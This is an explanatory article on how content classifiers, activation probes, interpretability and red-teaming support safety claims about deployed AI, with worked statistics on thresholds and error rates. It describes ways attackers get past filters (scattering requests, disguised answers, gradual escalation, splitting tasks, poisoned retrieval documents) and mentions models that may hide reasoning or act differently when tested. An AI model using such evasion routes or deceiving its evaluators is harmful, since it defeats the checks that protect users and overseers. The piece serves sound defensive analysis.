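# What interpretability, content filters and classifiers can guarantee about the safety of deployed AI systems

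## What the tools are and what a guarantee would mean

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text piece by piece, using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. Image generators do something comparable with pictures. Many of these systems' abilities are dual use, meaning that they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a model that can explain to a medical student how a toxin acts on the body may also be able to explain how to make it. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that keep a model from causing harm in use. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, uses the narrower term "misuse safeguards" for technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions out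 of a system.

Some of these tools screen the text or images that go into and come out of a model. Others read the model's internal activity while it runs. Interpretability methods try to explain what the model is computing. How well these tools can support a guarantee depends on what the guarantee promises, and explaining this requires a few terms. The examples all use one imaginary filter, built to stop requests about making a toxin.

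| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A model that assigns content a score or label | It gives "how do I make this toxin?" a score of 0.97, its estimate of the probability that the request is prohibited |
| Threshold | The score above which a classifier's output triggers action | At a threshold of 0.80, a score of 0.97 triggers action and 0.60 does not |
| Filter | A classifier or matching rule together with the action it triggers | The classifier, plus the instruction "refuse and log" |
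| False positive | A harmless item that the filter flags | A nurse's question about treating poisoning scores 0.85, and the filter blocks it |
| Miss | A harmful item that the filter does not flag | A real request for production steps scores 0.40 and passes |
| Jailbreak | A way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have stopped | A user rewords a refused request until the system answers it |
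| Activation | One of the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input | A value inside the model that rises as it processes the word "toxin" |

Sources define "jailbreak" differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the word to prompts designed to get round the model's own training to refuse, while *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), applies it to strategies against safeguards in general. Definitions of the stronger term, "universal jailbreak", vary more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts a strategy as universal if it consistently works on a majority of the test questions in a domain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), requires a mechanical recipe that turns a question into one the system answers as an unrestricted model would.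 A company could therefore truthfully report "no universal jailbreak found" under the second definition when the same claim would be false under the first.

### One request, start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to make a toxin. Companies layer their safeguards differently, but OpenAI has described its setup for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, in enough detail to follow.

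The same request can get different answers depending on which account sends it. OpenAI gives vetted life-science organisations some dual-use help that it denies to everyone else, and it can refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high risk. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes access safeguards, which keep people out altogether, from system safeguards, which act on people who already have access.

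The prompt classifier comes next. In the simple design that Clymer and colleagues imagine, it rejects a harmful request immediately and logs the incident. OpenAI's first tier is a fast classifier that only determines whether a message is about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, the classifier sends the conversation, without blocking it, to a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This second model assigns the generated response to a threat category and blocks it if the category is high risk. Cunningham and colleagues explain why the work is split. The first stage only escalates messages, so it can flag many harmless ones, which allows it to be small and use little compute. The nurse's question about poisoning would go to the second stage and, if that stage judged it correctly, be allowed through.

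The model itself may also decline a request. Refusal training is additional training that uses examples of prohibited and permitted requests to teach a model to turn down the prohibited ones. For biology, OpenAI does this training separately from that of its classifiers to "decorrelate" the two, so that they are less likely to miss the same requests. If each of two layers misses one harmful request in ten, and their misses are independent, both miss one in a hundred. If they miss the same requests, the second layer adds nothing and the figure stays at one in ten. The number of layers therefore doesn't measure how much protection they give, because that also depends on how independent their errors are.

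If the model begins to answer, it generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing new activations for each. OpenAI, writing in August 2026 about its internal monitoring, describes activation classifiers that inspect this internal activity at every sampled token. When the version that protects Astra's higher-risk uses detects a suspicious pattern, it pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The text then resumes or stops permanently. Cunningham and colleagues ran a linear probe, a small classifier based on a weighted sum of activations, on all traffic and used its score to select exchanges for closer examination.

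An output classifier checks the model's answer. Some answers look harmless without the question, so Cunningham and colleagues prefer a classifier that evaluates both together. It processes batches of tokens while the answer is being generated, so a flag stops the rest of the answer but cannot remove text that has already reached the user.

The remaining safeguards work later, on logs. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may pass it to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person, who can restrict, suspend or close it. Clymer and colleagues add reports to the authorities, payments to people who disclose jailbreaks, and daily retraining on whatever has turned up. These measures come too late to stop the first answer, but they make later ones harder to get, which matters a good deal if making the toxin takes ten answers.

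Not every request passes through every layer. OpenAI reserves the pausing mechanism for higher-risk uses. It also runs a separate monitor for actions that the model takes without authorisation, but this monitor does not cover Astra in one of the company's programming interfaces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. The Fable form has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A claim that a model is safe can therefore be checked only if it names the configuration.

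### Before release

All those layers deal with requests as they arrive. Before release, developers examine the model to see how it might handle requests that nobody has sent yet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's development and use into research in sandboxes (computing environments isolated from other systems), internal use with alignment tests and close monitoring, and external use.

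Tests at this stage measure different things. A capability test measures whether the model could help with a toxin at all, so testers may run it on a version without refusal training. A test of refusals needs the model with that training. When OpenAI tests Astra against jailbreaks in the robustness section of its card, it switches off the production safeguards to isolate the model's own resistance. The company says this measures only one layer. An alignment assessment examines whether the model pursues what its developers intended, including when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Anthropic uses an automated behavioural audit for part of that work in its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.

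Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activations. An investigator records these over many inputs, looks for patterns that accompany a recognisable concept, and then alters a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. One such pattern might correspond to "this is a test". If the model behaved worse with that pattern suppressed, its good results in ordinary tests would deserve less trust. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) argues for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because a model may omit incriminating steps from that reasoning.

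Interpretability research and the detector in the request path both use activations, and people sometimes credit one with the strengths of the other. The detector can score one kind of content within moments, even if no one understands why the score is high. Interpretability research produces a hypothesis about how the model works. That hypothesis may change a release decision or suggest a better detector, but it doesn't block anything by itself.

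### Proof, statistical bound and tested resistance

If the developer of the toxin filter says it is guaranteed to work, they could mean at least three quite different things.

A guarantee could be a proof that something holds for every input meeting stated conditions. Suppose a filter blocks any prompt containing one of fifty toxin names, spelled exactly as listed. An engineer can prove from the program's code that it blocks every such prompt, including prompts nobody has ever written, provided that the code in use is the code she analysed and that every prompt goes through it. A single prompt that contained a listed name and still got through would refute the claim. The proof does not cover a request that leaves the name out, so it remains valid even if the filter lets that request through. For classifiers that learn from examples, mathematicians can sometimes certify that small, precisely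 defined changes to an input will not change its label, but this too covers only the changes specified. Nobody has defined "requests for help in making a toxin" in a form a proof could use.

A statistical bound limits the failure rate, at a stated confidence, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. It doesn't cover every input, but its condition is closer to what people care about. Suppose the developer draws 3,000 harmful requests at random from last year's traffic, experts confirm that they are harmful, and the filter flags all of them. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent draws would be (1 − p)ⁿ. If we set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p, we get roughly 3/n, which is 0.1 per cent here. So the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the filter misses at most about one in a thousand requests of that kind, which still allows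 a thousand misses in a million.

Such a bound allows for some misses, so one miss does not refute it, but a dozen misses in a fresh random sample of 3,000 would be strong evidence against it. More often, the bound fails because its assumptions stop being true. It assumes that the draws are independent, the experts' labels are correct, the filter is unchanged, and next year's requests resemble last year's. Statisticians call a failure of the last assumption distribution shift. Attackers cause it on purpose when they reword a request until it gets past the filter, because requests chosen this way are not a random sample.

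Tested resistance, which concerns that person directly, is the finding that named testers, with stated effort and access, did not make a system fail. For example, twenty paid testers might each spend forty hours trying to get production steps for the toxin through the ordinary product, without success. That report would be wrong only if someone did succeed and the scoring missed it. People want to infer from it that others of similar skill will fail too, but that inference could be wrong even if the report is true, since an amateur might find a jailbreak over a weekend next month. Clymer and colleagues set out what the inference needs. The test questions must represent what real misusers would ask for, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in use. The testers must be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, with comparable resources and good incentives.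 The model must also behave in the test as it does in deployment.

Developers are fairly open about the limits of their defenses and tests. Cunningham and colleagues, writing about the kind of system their own company sells, say that "no defenses are perfectly robust". OpenAI says that finding no failures in its tests of whether Astra obeys restrictions does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. Results from jailbreak tests also become outdated as new jailbreaks appear, which is why the AI Security Institute asks developers to plan regular reassessment from the start.

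### Correct labels, no prohibited output, no harm

Good evidence for one claim about a safety tool may not support another. For example, "the toxin filter works" may mean that the classifier labels content correctly, that the system does not output prohibited content, or that people are not harmed.

To show that a classifier's labels are correct, a developer needs a written policy that defines the category and a sample that experts have labelled according to that policy. "Correct" then means consistent with the policy. If the policy prohibits production steps and permits questions about treatment, the nurse's question has a correct label. A request for help with a laboratory procedure that keeps failing may not have one until somebody decides whether the policy prohibits it, and measuring the classifier can't show whether that decision was sensible.

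A classifier that labels text correctly prevents prohibited output only if it is running on the interface in question, its flag triggers the right action, and that action comes before the text reaches the user. Output can also be clean when the label is wrong, because the model may refuse a request that the classifier missed. Only a test of the assembled system can therefore show how well it prevents prohibited output, and such a test needs a definition of prohibited output. Cunningham and colleagues have language models write a list of criteria for each test question, and they count an answer as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. By that rule, an answer that meets a third as many criteria counts as a success for the defence. The cut-off may be reasonable, but it is a choice, and a different one could change the result for the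 same transcripts.

The step from output to harm is the longest, and it can fail in either direction. Prohibited text may do no damage if the reader could have found it in a library or cannot act on it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, applies this idea in a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond what existing models and tools allow. OpenAI reasons similarly about biology. It is less worried about a single answer that slips past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

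Harm can also occur without any prohibited output. OpenAI's threat model for cyber attacks includes activity that is permissible piece by piece but harmful in combination. Blocking can cause harm too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that extra checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If a check keeps a defender from fixing a security flaw, a count of prohibited outputs will not include the resulting harm.

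Clymer and colleagues show what evidence for the third claim might look like by building a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level, for a hypothetical assistant. The developer first estimates how much harm novices would cause without the assistant, based on how long an attempt takes, its chance of success and how much time people are willing to spend. The developer then repeats the estimate for an assistant without safeguards, which saves novices time, and for one with safeguards, which slow them down. The difference between the last estimate and the first is the risk that the protected assistant adds. If an assistant saves a would-be poisoner 300 hours and getting round its safeguards takes 50, he still saves 250 hours, even though testers may have found the safeguards tiresome. Red-teaming can measure the time it takes to get round safeguards.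 Other inputs come from surveys of experts. For a toxin, the least certain input is probably how many people would try and how long they would persist, and testing the filter can't improve that estimate.

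## How text classifiers screen prompts and answers

To build a text classifier, a developer starts with a written policy that lists the prohibited categories and defines what counts as a violation in each. The developer gathers examples, labels them according to the policy, and trains a model to reproduce the labels. The trained model then scores new text, and a filter acts on the score.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early classifier of this kind from Meta. Its policy has six categories, including violence and hate, criminal planning, and illegal weapons. The researchers took opening prompts from an existing Anthropic dataset, used a Llama language model to write answers, and had Meta's in-house red team label every prompt and answer. The resulting 13,997 labelled pairs were spread very unevenly across the categories, with 3,915 prompts under criminal planning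 and 89 under suicide and self-harm. The researchers kept a quarter of the data for testing, which leaves about 22 self-harm prompts. By the calculation in the previous section, a classifier that caught all 22 could still miss about 13 per cent of self-harm prompts overall.

Llama Guard is a language model. Its input contains the list of categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as the score. The separate instructions matter because a question and its answer can deserve different labels. In the Llama Guard paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger, which is safe, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which counts as criminal planning.

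Many newer moderation models also work from a fixed list of harms. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes later versions of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard in this group. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3Guard also reports whether the assistant refused, and it has a third label, "controversial", for content between safe and unsafe. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, describes a second version of Qwen3Guard that updates its label at every token, so a developer can use it while an answer is still being generated.

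### Policies supplied at run time

Traditionally, people label examples according to a policy, and the classifier learns the policy only through those labels. If the policy changes, the developer needs new labels and another round of training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a freely downloadable model that instead takes the policy along with the content to be checked, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. With this model, the developer of our toxin filter could allow questions about antidotes by editing a paragraph of the policy.

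Llama Guard takes its category list as part of the input, so its policy can be changed to some extent without retraining. Inan and colleagues report success with policies it had not been trained on. But a classifier may not change its verdict to match a new policy. According to *SingGuard* (2026), classifiers trained on one policy often learn to predict labels from surface patterns rather than from the policy. Its remedy is to train on the same content under several policies, with the correct label determined separately for each.

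OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting a case as correct only if the model got every label right. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a score of 46.3 per cent for the larger version, against 32.5 per cent for the general model it was built from. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

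In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne gave models 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty, and asked for the exact set of rules that each conversation broke. The simplest policies contain independent rules. The next add exceptions and conditions, and the hardest also use invented concepts, so a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety.

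| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| About 29 rules, with exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| About 33 rules, in invented concepts | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

These figures don't measure how often a filter would miss a conversation that breaks the rules, because a filter that finds five of six broken rules still blocks the conversation. Language models also wrote and labelled the test, so some apparent errors may be errors in the labels. In the second row, gpt-oss-safeguard received one rule at a time, with the relevant context already organised, and handled exceptions far better, so its main difficulty seems to be combining the parts of a long policy. A developer could check rules separately, but that would mean around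 29 checks per conversation. Zhang and colleagues also found that models matched keywords without checking who had said what. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied as one the chatbot endorsed.

Reasoning about a policy also takes time. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16 per cent of total compute in some of its launches, so it runs small, fast classifiers first. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) instead trains a model to compress its reasoning into ten internal steps. The resulting classifier ran about eleven times as fast as a similar-sized model that reasons in writing, and its average accuracy was 84.5 per cent.

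### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic generates training examples for its classifiers from a written policy, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It lists permitted content, such as high-school chemistry, and prohibited content, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes questions across all these categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes answers that are refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they add attacks that a model invents. Harmless text from contractors helps the classifiers learn what not to flag.

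From this material they trained two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. The output classifier must act before the answer is complete, so at each token t it produces a score z and estimates whether the whole answer will turn out harmful. It could use the current score or the highest one so far. The highest score fits the way the filter works, since the filter cannot withdraw a decision to stop, but only the highest-scoring token then contributes to learning, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two:

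p(t) = (1 − ω) · σ(z at token t) + ω · (the highest σ(z) up to token t)

Here σ converts a score into a probability, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. As ω rises, the classifier shifts from learning from every token to learning the task it will perform in use.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and gave them ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical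 as a product.

One report looked like a complete success until the researchers traced it to a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. They didn't count it against the classifier, which is reasonable if the aim is to improve the classifier, but a user would still have received the text.

The paper's much lower figures for added refusals and compute come from a different system, with smaller classifiers, a constitution about chemical weapons and many more harmless categories. This system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations) in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, and increased compute by 23.7 per cent. Anthropic's later account, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that it cut the jailbreak success rate in automated tests from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The paid red-teamers spent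 their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so their results are not direct evidence about this system. The later account mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty on the first generation. The 2025 paper reports none, and the later account does not explain the difference.

### The 2026 system

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer, harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. These attacks also weakened the model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because the variation suggests that attackers could find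 methods that weaken the model less.

Their first change was to evaluate the question and answer together, using what they call an exchange classifier. An answer about "food flavourings" can seem harmless until it is read with a prompt that uses the phrase as code for something else. The exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more compute than the previous generation, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of an updated version. The smaller one checked all traffic and passed on about 10 per cent of it. Together with other efficiency improvements, this reduced the compute needed by a factor of 5.4.

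The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. Because the probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, it costs almost nothing to run. It escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger exchange classifier, and the system then combined their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the probe puts the probability of harm at 80 per cent and the classifier at 30 per cent, the scores are 1.39 and −0.85, the weighted sum is 0.38, and the combined probability is about 59 per cent. The system blocks the exchange if the result is above its threshold. Combining the two helps because they make different mistakes. The probe and the external classifier agreed less in how they ranked past jailbreak attempts than two external classifiers did.

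| System | Added compute (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper reports a 40-fold cost reduction for the last system relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. Relative to the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the new system adds roughly 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

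The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. The researchers ran the classifiers as a "shadow deployment", a trial on live traffic that does not affect the answers. Anthropic's summary describes the figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, down 87 per cent from 0.38 per cent. The paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system flags, which would include any flagged correctly. In the paper's own comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073 per cent, so the drop is closer to a third, and the cascade without a probe refused fewer queries still. The measurements come from different periods, so small differences may not mean much.

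### What 1,736 hours of red-teaming established

Anthropic's red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. No attack drew answers to all eight target questions that were comparable in detail to an undefended model's, with the cut-off again at half the undefended model's score. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, drew answers to more than five of the eight, and the paper calls it a high-risk vulnerability. The paper's definition of a universal jailbreak requires only a majority of the questions, which this attack achieved, so "no universal jailbreak" is true here only if all eight are required.

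Requiring all eight answers is a defensible standard if an attacker needs every one. Suppose a process takes ten steps and the attacker has an independent 60 per cent chance of getting useful instructions for each. He gets all ten only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that partial jailbreaks give much less help than universal ones. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because an attack that works on one chemistry question will often work on the next, and someone who fails can try again.

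In the table, the final system appears the hardest to break, but the counts are small. If it and the previous generation were equally hard to break per attempt, the final system would still show at most one vulnerability about 15 per cent of the time by chance. Between rounds, Anthropic raised the top reward, replaced half the questions and gave participants practice material. Those changes make the rates harder to compare, but they probably helped the attackers, which makes the final system's low count more impressive.

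The result measures how well the system resisted the people in the bounty programme, who asked eight preset CBRN questions with the time and rewards they had. It doesn't show that nobody can extract a single harmful answer, or that the system resists people with better tools. The programme had found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade without the probe, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

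### Requests that a text classifier cannot judge

A classifier can work as its developer intended and still pass something harmful because the policy does not mention it. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to do this by taking harmful examples, deleting the relevant category from the policy's list and changing the label to "safe". This makes the policy adjustable, but a harm that nobody has listed should also be labelled safe. Similarly, a constitution about CBRN weapons gives no protection against fraud. Adding a category is fairly quick with synthetic data and quicker with gpt-oss-safeguard, but someone has to notice the harm first.

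Intent is harder for a classifier to detect. If a nurse and a poisoner send identical text, both get the same score. Earlier messages may help. For example, some of Anthropic's red-teamers tried leading up to a harmful request gradually, and a classifier that evaluates the whole conversation might catch this. It loses that evidence when the user starts a new conversation. Linking conversations requires account records, and a user can get around those by opening a second account.

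Text classifiers can miss a harmful task when someone divides it into harmless parts. If all the parts are in one conversation, the model may combine them in its answer, where an exchange classifier can evaluate the result. If users ask for the parts separately and combine the answers themselves, every answer may comply with the policy. A stricter threshold would block many legitimate questions without identifying the person combining the answers. Anthropic's red-teaming graded answers to preset questions, so it could not measure how much someone might learn from a hundred permitted answers.

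There is less evidence about how well classifiers work in less widely used languages. Sharma and colleagues include translations in their training data, which should help. OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 85.3 per cent of a set of exam questions correctly in Spanish, 72.7 per cent in Swahili and 60.2 per cent in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that this test does not directly measure classification, but a model that understands Yoruba less well will probably apply a policy to Yoruba text less reliably. The problem could be hidden in an overall miss rate, because a language with little traffic hardly affects the average.

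### When the output is an action

Many systems now act as well as write, and an action's danger may depend on where it takes place. "Turn on the stove" is a harmless instruction in one kitchen but starts a fire in another. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six guardrails (the usual term for filters around a model) on a language model controlling a simulated household robot. They kept the robot's software fixed and added one guardrail at a time. Some guardrails checked the instruction, some the robot's plan, and some each action just before it happened. The tests used 300 safe household tasks and 300 unsafe ones, with five types of jailbreak applied to the unsafe instructions. The researchers recorded whether the guardrail intervened and whether the harm occurred in the simulator.

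The table shows a selection of the results with GPT-4o as the planner, averaged over the five jailbreaks.

| Guardrail and what it checks | Steps in on unsafe tasks | Harm occurs on unsafe tasks | Steps in on safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.74% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, instruction only | 60.00% | 20.10% | 2.68% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, instruction and camera image | 45.54% | 28.55% | 1.67% |
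| AgentSpec, each action | 19.53% | 35.55% | 3.36% |
| RoboSafe, each action | 92.76% | 5.75% | 91.00% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its checking each action against the state of the room. But it stepped in almost as often on safe tasks as on unsafe ones. With RoboSafe running, the robot completed 11.33 per cent of the safe tasks, down from 64.77 per cent without a guardrail, and took more than four times as long.

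RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans, intervened on about 18 per cent of unsafe tasks, yet harm fell by almost 24 percentage points. The researchers credit its ability to make the robot replan. Replanning can't explain the whole drop if the other 82 per cent of tasks ran as they would have without RoboGuard, so either it changed some plans without a recorded intervention or the robot's behaviour varied between runs.

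Adding camera images made both of the learned classifiers in the test miss more dangerous instructions, even though images should help a guardrail judge a physical situation. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household scenery makes the warning signs in an instruction less prominent. The images also reduced false alarms, so the extra misses may be partly due to the classifiers becoming more lenient overall.

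The type of jailbreak also made a large difference. When attackers reworded an instruction in innocent language but kept the same physical act, Llama Guard's check of the instruction let 67.22 per cent through. It let through only 14.77 per cent from one automated attack, which left more signs in the wording.

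## Error rates, thresholds and the cost of a wide safety margin

A classifier's scores for harmful and harmless requests overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups completely. If the developer of our toxin filter lowers its threshold from 0.80 to 0.30, the filter catches the request for production steps that scored 0.40 but also blocks more questions from nurses. If she raises it to 0.90, the filter lets through the nurse's question that scored 0.85, along with any harmful request that has the same score.

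As a rough model, suppose that harmless and harmful scores form two bell curves of equal width, with the harmful curve centred 2.37 standard deviations higher. Each row of this table corresponds to one threshold.

| Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 23% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 76% |
| 0.05% | 82% |

Researchers often summarise this trade-off in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of harmless items flagged, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

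The classifier in the table has a high AUROC, 0.953, but it would miss four in five harmful requests at a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent, which is about the share of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 system refused. The AUROC covers all thresholds, including ones no product could use because they flag half of all harmless traffic. Under the same assumptions, a classifier would need an AUROC of about 0.99996 to miss only 1 per cent of harmful requests at that false positive rate.

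### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Many assistants search a collection of documents and read the results before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can poison it by planting false answers. Some developers use filters to remove poisoned documents before the model reads them. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested several such filters, including a scorer they trained themselves.

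One study found that the poisoned documents in common tests contain giveaways that come from how they are constructed. In the medical test, for example, the poisoned documents were much shorter than the genuine ones, so a filter could do well by measuring length. The researchers then removed the giveaways and kept the false answers.

| Filter and test | AUROC | Poison missed at the filter's own threshold | Genuine documents removed at that threshold | Poison missed when 5% of genuine documents are removed |
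|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, general questions, original poison | 0.953 | 19.1% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| RAGuard, general questions, giveaway removed | 0.758 | 76.3% | 6.1% | 79.6% |
| The researchers' scorer, medical, original poison | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The researchers' scorer, medical, giveaway removed | 0.953 | 98.6% | 0.0% | 32.1% |

RAGuard, a published filter, missed about a fifth of the poison on the original general questions, and the researchers' scorer missed nearly all of it in the altered medical documents, although both had an AUROC of 0.953. This can happen because AUROC measures how well a filter ranks documents, not where its threshold is set. For example, if genuine documents score 0.01, poisoned ones score 0.90 and the threshold is 0.50, a change that lowers the poison's scores to 0.10 leaves the ranking perfect, but the filter catches nothing. A lower threshold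 can catch some of the missed poison, and the scorer's misses fell to 32.1 per cent when the researchers allowed it to remove 5 per cent of genuine documents. Changing RAGuard's threshold would not help much, because it lost much of its ability to rank the documents once they were altered.

The most dramatic result comes from the researchers' own scorer, and each test used only 40 questions. A different type of model, trained on the same features, caught all of the altered medical poison. So the experiment shows that a scorer can have a high AUROC and still have a useless threshold, but it doesn't show how often this happens in products.

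Kumar and Sahaym also surveyed 21 published evaluations of such defences. Twelve gave no false positive rate at the threshold the defence would use. Only one reported a ranking measure, so missing false positive rates are the more common problem in this field. A miss rate means little without a false positive rate. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests on financial documents, part of a defence called TrustRAG missed only 0.9 per cent of the poisoned documents but removed 66.5 per cent of the genuine ones.

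### Choosing a threshold by cost

If a classifier's score is a reliable probability p that a request is harmful, a developer can derive the threshold from the cost of each error. Letting the request through costs p × (cost of a miss) on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × (cost of a mistaken block). If a miss is ρ times as costly as a mistaken block, blocking is the better choice whenever

p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

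At ρ = 20 the threshold is about 5 per cent, and at ρ = 10,000 it is about 0.01 per cent. A developer who fears a catastrophe should therefore block many requests that are almost certainly harmless. But the rule assumes that 5 per cent of the requests scored at 5 per cent are harmful in actual use, and this did not hold for the altered medical poison. Changing the threshold may also have little effect if nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1. In 12 of Kumar and Sahaym's 26 test conditions, the cost-based rule made the same decisions as a fixed threshold of 0.5.

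### Five thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and flags 0.05 per cent of the rest. On an average day it raises 99 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms are real. This classifier is far better than the one in the first table, but most of its alarms are still false because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one.

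Whether 5,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If it stops a single answer, 5,000 people may have to rephrase a question. If it closes an account or sends a report to the police, about 98 per cent of those actions will be mistakes, so a developer needs further checks before acting. At two minutes per alarm, human review would take 170 hours a day, the work of about 21 full-time reviewers.

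Now suppose the developer lowers the threshold until the classifier flags 1 per cent of harmless exchanges. False alarms rise to about 100,000 a day, and the classifier can catch at most one more harmful exchange, the one it was missing. The change is worthwhile only if that miss is at least as bad as 95,000 mistaken blocks. Missing an exchange that gives advice on a petty fraud is almost certainly not that bad, but missing one that gives help with a weapon could be.

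### Repeated attempts and overlapping layers

If a filter misses 1 per cent of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are rarely independent. Someone who sends the same text 100 times will probably get the same result each time, while someone who learns from each refusal may have a better than 63 per cent chance.

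The failed attempts also leave a record. If the developer suspends an account after five blocked requests, an attacker has only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding before suspension, and then needs a new account to continue. But some users trigger more false alarms than others, and a toxicologist might trigger five in an afternoon and be suspended.

If two layers each miss 5 per cent of harmful requests and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.25 per cent. If the second layer instead misses half of what gets past the first, the combined miss rate is 2.5 per cent, ten times as high. Over 100 independent attempts, an attacker's chance of at least one success is about 22 per cent in the first case and 92 per cent in the second.

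### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

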